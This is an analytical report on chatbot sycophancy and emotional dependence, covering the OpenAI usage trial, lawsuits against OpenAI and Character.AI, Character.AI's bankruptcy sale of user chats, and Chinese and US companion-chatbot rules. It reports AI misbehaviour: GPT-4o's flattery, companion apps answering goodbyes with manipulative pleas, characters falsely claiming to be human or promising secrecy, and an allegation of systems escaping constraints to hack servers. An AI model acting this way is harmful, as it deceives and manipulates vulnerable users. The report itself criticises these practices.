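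The researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily and assigned each person a version (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers tracked how lonely participants were, how much they socialised with other people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether their use had become problematic.

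Neither the assigned version nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. In an earlier version of the paper, people using voice appeared to do better than people using text at typical levels of use, but the advantage shrank with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less. The revised analysis doesn't support these claims, so they are best treated as unconfirmed.

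The chatbots did behave differently. In the earlier analysis, for instance, the engaging voice ignored signs that a user needed space in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. Four weeks may be too short for such differences to affect users' loneliness, or the voice may matter less than people assumed, much as tone made little difference in the sycophancy experiments.

In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. People who trusted it more or saw it as a friend also tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the study.

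The link could also run the other way, with unhappy people spending more time with a chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely or dependent each person was at the start, which helps, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could still make someone both lonelier and more likely to chat. The trial assigned people a voice and a topic but let them decide how long to talk. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would need to limit some people's time at random. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people more or less lonely.

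The people who were doing worst also used the product most, so to a company that watches engagement, they would look like its most satisfied customers. Whether the chatbot made them lonely or they were already lonely, a developer that wants to protect them has to measure something besides use.

The trial took place months before HH, so it can't show how the April update affected users. But its results gave OpenAI reason to be careful with heavy users by early 2025, shortly before the company released a model that people were more likely to come back to.

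### OpenAI's reply and current practice

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention". OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It does track how often they return, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. The statement also concedes that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

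The distinction between time spent and return visits is reasonable. Someone who asks one question every morning and then gets on with the day doesn't have a problem, and a tool that nobody returns to is probably useless. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery also makes people more willing to return. A return rate can fairly measure usefulness only if the company has another way to detect flattery.

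In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April failure, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. A few days later it said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. In August it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than answer for them.

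OpenAI also began to treat emotional reliance as a safety risk. In May 2025 it admitted that its research on the subject wasn't yet part of its process for releasing models. In October it announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

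Some outside evidence suggests that the product improved. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

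OpenAI remained under pressure to bring people back. That October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality.

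OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without making its chatbot sycophantic, for example by offering faster answers or better search. But the people responsible for meeting the target also help decide which version to release, as they did in April. New versions now have to pass sycophancy tests as well, and the strictness of those tests will affect how sycophantic the chatbot is more than any statement of purpose will.

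Advertising gives OpenAI another incentive to keep people chatting. In early 2026, it began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. A monthly subscription brings in the same amount however long the customer chats, and long chats use more computing power, but with ads a longer visit can bring in more money. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. The second promise bears on dependence, but outsiders can't check it without seeing which measures the company uses to choose between models.

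### The lawsuits by Florida and eight other states

Several US states now accuse OpenAI of knowing about such risks and misleading the public. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, after an investigation that the state had widened to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In the suit, the state alleges that ChatGPT spurred young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

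On 28 September Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction. It wants OpenAI to stop developing models without guardrails from a third party and to stop offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The first demand has little to do with dependence. Florida bases its request partly on incidents in which OpenAI's systems allegedly escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). News outlets had reported no ruling on the request by early December.

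In mid-October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, coaches people to harm themselves or others, and feigns compassion while preying on teenagers and vulnerable adults. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states argue that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it had tested ChatGPT adequately.

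OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. In a statement to Levy (2026) for *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. It also pointed to its break reminders and outside experts, and asked for industry-wide rules.

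The average is a weak defence against this charge. If 95 teenagers use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and five use it for an hour and a half, the average is only 14 minutes. In the four-week trial, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. OpenAI could answer the states better by publishing how many teenagers spend hours a day on ChatGPT and what they talk about.

OpenAI has a somewhat stronger argument on timing. The incidents in the complaints may all date from before August 2026, when the company released ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any safer, and in October Common Sense Media said that some of its protections didn't work as intended. A safer product would weaken the case for keeping minors off ChatGPT now, though it wouldn't excuse a past deception.

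OpenAI's account of the April update could help either side. In it, the company admits that it released a model without testing for a fault that its own guidelines warned against. But OpenAI disclosed this within a week, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects others to copy Florida's approach. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), he calls the suit a likely "plaintiff's playbook" against chatbot companies, whether or not it succeeds.

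If any of the cases reaches discovery, the states could demand the HH test results and staff messages about them. Those records would show how much better HH was at bringing people back and how much that influenced OpenAI's decision to release it.

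## Character.AI: a product built on attachment

OpenAI treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk. Companion chatbots, however, are designed for a lasting emotional or social relationship with the user, so attachment is much of what their makers sell. Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, is one of the best known. Its users invent characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). State attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in an October 2026 court filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

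### How a companion product is designed

A companion keeps the same name, personality and history from one conversation to the next. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* describes people talking with characters for weeks or months while the company stores every exchange. A character with access to that history can ask a user how last week's exam went. The history also makes it harder to switch to a competitor, where the user would have to start over without it.

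Some characters claim to be human. In November 2026 Andelka Phillips, who teaches technology law, asked chatbots on several companion apps whether they were human. On Character.AI, a character playing Oscar Wilde replied "I am quite human, I assure you", as Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape*. Chatbots on Nastia and Kindroid also claimed to be human, while Pi answered that it was an AI. A few chats can't establish how common such claims are, and an adult presumably knows that a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde isn't human.

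A character playing a therapist is a more serious matter. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one that told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the company stored the chats on its servers and later put them up for sale.

Developers also decide how a companion reaches people who have closed the app and how long a session can last. A phone notification can carry the character's name, so that a company's reminder looks like a message from a friend. A character will reply all night unless the developer sets a limit, and Character.AI set no daily limit for teenagers until late 2025.

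All of these features have ordinary uses. For example, someone improvising a detective story wants a suspect who stays in character, remembers the alibi and is available late at night.

### Replies to a goodbye

A company can keep people talking to its chatbot by making it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations more than half did.

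The researchers then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They rated 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found no manipulative replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing.

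To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time people stayed | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
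|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues found that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but that multiple is large partly because people who received a neutral goodbye left almost immediately. The most effective reply kept people about 82 seconds longer.

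Many of the participants who kept typing still wanted to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% were polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

Hinting at one more thing to say worked best. It made people more curious without increasing their enjoyment or their inclination to quit the app. Begging and grabbing put people off, so a company that watches for complaints would probably remove those replies and keep the hint.

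Staying an extra minute is far from dependence. The participants also had no relationship with the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. On a real app, the effect could wear off as users learn to recognize the tactic, or it could build up with repeated use. If Character.AI's users say goodbye about as often as those in the three other sets, only 3% to 6% of its conversations would contain a manipulative reply.

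The study can't establish that anyone planned this behaviour. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, and a character written as a possessive vampire may refuse to let someone leave because that fits the role. The model may also have learned the behaviour from fiction. The researchers cite Flourish as evidence that a developer's intentions matter, but it is only one app and differs from the others in several ways. Whether anyone planned the behaviour may not matter for causal responsibility. Three academics found it by sending 200 goodbyes to each app, and any of the developers could have done the same.

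### The evidence that companions help

The same researchers have also found that AI companions relieve loneliness. In one of their earlier studies, people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after their conversations. In another, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief.

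This seems to conflict with the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which the heaviest users ended up worse off, but both results could be right. A conversation may make someone feel better every evening while they gradually stop phoning their friends, and one week is too short to detect that. The earlier study also limited use of the companion to 15 minutes a day, while the commercial apps have no such limit. The best evidence that companions help therefore comes from short sessions, and a developer could cap sessions without losing the benefit the study found.

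For someone housebound or recently widowed, an AI companion may also be better than the realistic alternative, which could be no conversation at all. Any rule that made these products worse for everyone would deprive these users of some of that benefit.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, its two founders, and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after using the app for months. She alleged that characters had drawn him into romantic and sexual conversations, that some had presented themselves as real people, including a therapist, and that the company had released the app knowing it was dangerous for children.

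Garcia's complaint focused on characters that looked and sounded human and claimed to be human, the lack of effective age checks, weak protection from sexual content and inadequate warnings. It did not treat talking to a fictional character as a defect. Kentucky's attorney general later went further in his own suit, which describes the company's treatment of children as an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment", according to Phillips.

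The case depended first on whether an app is a product. Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if nobody proves it was careless. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods such as ladders and cars, not to the ideas in a book. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its characters' words as speech, much as it protects films and video games.

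On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech.

Her distinction works well for age checks, which don't depend on what an app's characters say. It is harder to apply to a character that claims to be human, because the claim consists of words but the developer can train the model to make or avoid it. Much of what makes a companion engaging, including its replies to goodbyes, is likewise both words and a design choice.

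The ruling also came before anyone had tested the evidence. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim. Judge Conway decided that a chatbot's design can be the subject of a product liability claim, but she did not decide whether Character.AI's design was defective.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant that no jury decided whether the design was defective, what the company knew, or whether the app caused a death that may have had several causes, and no court decided how far Google was responsible for a company whose founders it had hired. Because the amount is secret, other developers can't tell what a similar design might cost them. Future plaintiffs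 can cite Judge Conway's reasoning, but other courts don't have to follow it.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. In the meantime it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap. Teenagers could still use characters in more restricted formats, such as guided stories. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

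This shows that the company could have limited teenagers' sessions at any time, without a new model. That doesn't mean the earlier version was legally defective. US courts generally don't accept a later safety measure as proof of an earlier defect, because doing so would discourage companies from making improvements.

The change could be painful for the teenagers who were most attached, and they had less than four weeks' notice. Lowering the cap in steps was a sensible way to soften it. The ban works only if the company knows its users' ages. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult can carry on as before if the age checks miss them.

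### Why the company went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

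According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company listed the legal costs of lawsuits as one cause of its bankruptcy. It also said that the business would have been unsustainable even without those costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Devoted users may have increased Character.AI's losses. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation, so a cap on free sessions would have saved money. But a large and loyal following can also attract investors, who valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and some free users eventually subscribe. Character.AI's failure shows that attachment is hard to turn into profit, but companies may keep trying.

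### The auction and the users' chats

Character.AI auctioned its assets on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app and will pay $24.7 million in cash, as The News International reports in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026). Character.AI values the bid at over $32 million, including other consideration. It had chosen Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder one day after the firm was incorporated, and tried to keep the firm's backer secret. The judge would approve the opening bid only if the backer was disclosed (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The backer was Octave, a New York investment firm.

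The accounts and chats are the most disputed part of the sale. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's standard sale contract contained none of them. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's bankruptcy official asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, but the judge did not require one.

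In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. They argued that state law bars the company from selling sensitive chats or chats that users wrote as minors, and that the app can't be sold without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. At a minimum, they wanted children's conversations and other sensitive information excluded from the sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the data covers more than 21 million US accounts and includes location-related information and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The agreement with the opening bidder did not require the bidder to keep the existing privacy protections.

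The company argues that its privacy policy already allows the transfer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it adds that the buyer will run the app and needs the chats so that people can continue their conversations. It also says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them.

That meets much of the states' objection, though apparently not all of it. Someone who wrote to a character at 15 and is now 19 has an adult account, and the company's statement doesn't exclude their old chats. It also wouldn't protect children who registered as adults undetected.

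Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the data behind its models. A pause would be expensive, because at the reported rate of loss the $24.7 million would cover only about three months of operation. But a court can't retrieve 21 million people's conversations once a buyer has passed them on. As of 5 December the court had not approved the sale. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month.

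### What happens to responsibility

The bankruptcy breaks up the developer, so no single successor takes over everything it controlled.

| Part of the company | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| The founders, and a licence to the technology | Google, in 2024 |
| The chief executive | Disney, in September 2026 |
| Another licence to the technology, and some legal claims the company holds | Disney, for $20 million, if the court approves |
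| The app, brand, models and adult accounts | Smirks and Pangs, if the court approves |
| Debts and most claims over past conduct | The bankrupt company |

Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left for Disney less than four weeks before the bankruptcy filing, and *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) says he expected some of the technical staff to follow. So the people who knew most about how the product worked have gone to companies that won't be running it.

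The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms is responsible for what it does with the app after the sale, but generally not for what happened before. People with older claims would have to share what remains with the other creditors. The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before it pays its lawyers. Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits, although states can usually continue to enforce their consumer protection laws.

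A legal right against a developer is worth much less if the developer has no money. The families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which could pay. If courts held only the company that runs the app responsible, a wealthy backer could benefit from a risky design and leave a start-up with the liability.

### What happens to dependent users

Character.AI told its users in October that it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. They could download their data or delete their accounts. A download preserves the conversations but doesn't include the model that produced the character's replies, so someone who had talked to the same character every night for two years would have been able to reread those conversations but not continue them.

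A sale avoids the shutdown, but the companion may still change. The new owner can replace the model, raise the price or remove features. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described something like grief, as some ChatGPT users did when they lost access to GPT-4o.

Attached users also have less freedom to protect their privacy. A person who uses Character.AI for fun can delete the account if they dislike the new owner. A dependent user would lose their companion by doing so, and may therefore accept terms they would refuse from any other company. The court could help by requiring the buyer to ask each user before receiving their chats, and to keep the promises that applied when users wrote them. Users would still depend on the buyer, but they would have more say over who reads their conversations.

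### Larger companies offer companions too

Much bigger companies have built similar products. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious character. Users could raise their relationship level with Ani by talking to it. Meta has offered AI characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people also talk to their friends.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it had since removed that part of the rules. Later that month, 44 attorneys general cited the Reuters report in a letter to AI companies, published by their national association, NAAG (2025). They urged the companies to look at children "through the eyes of a parent". In September the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from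 Character.AI, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

These companies can afford losses that ruined a start-up, so their users are less likely to lose a companion to bankruptcy. The companies can also pay damages. But a large company can drop a companion for reasons unrelated to the people attached to it, and its users can't rely on a court-supervised sale to keep the character running.

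## China's rules on emotional dependence and the laws of other countries

In July 2026 the companies behind Doubao and Qwen, China's two most popular AI apps, removed the custom characters that millions of users had been talking to. They did so because of new national rules, which forbid companies from designing chatbots to make users emotionally dependent. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued these Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July.

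### Which products and aims the Measures cover

The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking, and that offer the public in mainland China continuing emotional interaction, such as comfort or company. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if these involve no continuing emotional interaction. A product sold as a study helper might therefore fall under the rules if a teenager talks to it every night about being lonely. In its summary *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the Measures apply to providers based abroad.

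Article 10 lists aims that a provider may not pursue, including replacing people's social contact, controlling their psychology and drawing them into addiction or dependence. Few companies would write down such an aim. A rule about aims alone would probably have missed the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter people, because nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted it to.

Article 8 prohibits providers from catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also prohibits manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Latham & Watkins and a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) both use "and" to join dependence or addiction with damaged relationships, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* treats damage to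 relationships as a separate violation. If the "and" is right, a regulator may have to show that a user's marriage or friendships suffered, which would be much harder than showing that the chatbot flattered the user.

### What providers have to do

Providers must tell every user that they are talking to an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, the app must remind the user to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' summary links this reminder to signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone, and only an additional pop-up is tied to such signs. An adult can close either message and keep using the app, because the Measures set no time limit for adults.

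The rule on ending a session is stricter. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must end the session promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to 37% of goodbyes on five companion apps. Most of those replies would probably break this rule if a goodbye counted as a request to stop. The rule is one of the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can say goodbye to an app repeatedly and record how it responds.

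If a user shows extreme distress, the chatbot has to respond calmly and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is in danger or they face a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at registration.

The Measures bar anyone under 18 from having a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other service the Measures cover. Providers must offer a minors' mode with time limits and let parents receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

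Users can copy or delete their chats, and a provider needs their explicit consent to give the chats to another company unless a law provides otherwise. Such a rule would have put Character.AI's users in a stronger position when the company auctioned their conversations.

Providers must assess a service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment exists before listing the app.

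The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Character.AI was losing that much money roughly every two and a half hours. Other measures matter far more to a company with millions of users. Regulators can halt new registrations or order the company to stop offering the service, and an app store can remove the app.

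### How the rules changed after the draft

The regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025 and revised it substantially after public comment. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation of the draft.

| | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction, with no list of exclusions | Continuing emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants and similar tools excluded |
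| Users' emotions | Providers assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers respond when they find signs of crisis or dependence |
| Suicide risk | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes; no human takeover specified |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and safety warnings |
| Minors | Companions allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
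| Training on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The exclusions narrowed the rules the most. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out that the draft could have covered nearly every public chatbot, since most sound human and will discuss feelings if a user brings them up. They doubted that the regulator wanted to cover so many. Chinese companies train their models on users' chats and would have lost much of that data if they had to ask each user for permission. Singer and Sheehan correctly expected the training rule to soften too.

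Between the draft and the final text, the government became stricter about children and more lenient about older people. The draft would have prohibited a widow from talking to a chatbot that imitates her husband, but the final text allows it. The Measures also encourage companionship services for the elderly, and the State Council's "AI+" plan calls for faster development of companion apps.

### What companies changed and how users reacted

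Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Qwen had about 166 million. Both shut down user-built characters on 15 July, ten days after announcing the change. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its user-built characters on 30 June. All three kept their general assistants, Just Security reports.

The Measures did not require this for adults, who are still allowed to have AI partners. The companies chose the simplest way to keep their main products outside the rules while the exact meaning of "continuing emotional interaction" was still unclear. So the government and the companies both helped cause the loss.

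On the social network Rednote, some people mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners and trained over years to speak like them. Others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Some parents of small children were relieved. These posts don't show how many people felt each way, but they closely resemble the reaction to the retirement of GPT-4o.

ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with characters. The people most attached to a character may therefore have moved from a general assistant to a product designed for attachment. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification. The app's mode for minors has only four characters left, all teachers or homework helpers, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's ID or phone number. Smaller companion apps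 also kept running. It is too early to tell whether people in China have become less dependent on chatbots or have changed apps.

A longer transition would have been kinder, because ten days is little time to say goodbye to something a person has talked to every evening for two years. The Measures require advance notice when a service closes but don't specify how much.

### California and New York

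California and New York regulated companion chatbots before China did. New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026.

| | China | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | To all users | When a reasonable person might think it human | To all users, every three hours |
| Break reminders | All users, every two hours | Known minors, every three hours | The AI notice is meant to interrupt long use |
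| Suicide risk | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to a crisis service | Detect the risk and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Enforcement | Regulators | Injured users can sue | The state attorney general |

SB 243 doesn't apply to customer service chatbots, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*. Neither state's law prohibits companies from designing products to make adults dependent.

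Singer and Sheehan note that California's right to sue lets companies choose how to prevent harm, knowing that they may have to pay if they fail. But as TechInformed's *California passes SB 243* explains, users must show that they were injured because the company broke the law. Someone who talks to an AI companion for five hours a day and gradually stops seeing friends would find that hard to show, especially if the company had displayed every required notice.

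*Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026), an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, attributes the difference between American and Chinese law to how each country regards users. On this account, American law lets adults decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervenes only in emergencies such as suicide, while Chinese law treats users as vulnerable in the relationship and tries to shape the product itself. The contrast is fair for adults, but the American states have since moved closer to China's approach for children.

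California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act can be liable. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) states that companies must also either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. OpenAI supported the law.

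New York followed on 28 October with S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include suggesting that the chatbot is human, claiming a relationship with the user, and flattering them. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so a few violations could cost more than the largest fine in China's Measures.

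New York's new law also covers more products than China's, which regulates only a narrow group. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition broad enough to include any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language. A customer service or technical assistance tool is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose," so a general assistant such as ChatGPT would not be exempt. Although New York's law regulates most chatbots, it does so only to protect minors, while China's covers users of all ages.

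### The objection that dependence is too vague

Unclear rules are hard for companies to follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and the behaviour New York prohibits begins. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-like Interaction Services*, argue that China's final Measures still need better definitions. They also criticise how the Measures identify vulnerable people, and propose considering a user's mental state as well.

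China usually leaves the details to technical standards. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee that drafts these standards. Under his proposal, a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognises emotions, the emotions it recognises change its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style.

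This is clearer than the Measures, but it could cover too much. If an AI maths tutor detects that a student is frustrated and gives an easier hint, it meets the first two conditions. A developer could avoid the rules by making the tutor ignore frustration, but that would make it worse at teaching.

Many of the rules don't require a definition of dependence. A company can track whether two hours have passed, end a session when asked and refuse to sell virtual partners to 15-year-olds without deciding who is dependent. From January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington similarly restrict specific tactics with minors, such as messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. Rules of this kind would cover less conduct than a general ban on inducing dependence, but they would give companies less reason to remove harmless features as a precaution.

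Just Security points out that China's required safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, which appears only indirectly, for example in data on how long people use the service. Companies could measure dependence directly with the questionnaires researchers already use and report the results.

### The objection that companies will watch users' feelings

To detect dependence, a company has to examine what people tell its chatbot. The draft explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and to have a human operator take over when someone clearly brought up suicide. According to Singer and Sheehan, the scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final Measures leave out both requirements, but providers must still act on signs of dependence they discover.

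Detection will also often flag the wrong people, because serious attachment is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed potentially heightened attachment, or 150 in every 100,000. If a detector found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 135 attached users and nearly 1,000 others, so about seven out of eight warnings would go to the wrong person.

The harm from a mistaken detection depends on the response it triggers. Under the Measures, signs of dependence trigger only a pop-up, which is a minor nuisance if it is unnecessary. An unnecessary call to someone's emergency contact is worse. China limits these calls to cases of serious danger or loss, but a person writing a story about suicide could still trigger one by mistake. California's alerts to parents could also reach the wrong person, such as a violent father whose teenager has told a chatbot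 about hurting themselves because of him and needs help from someone else.

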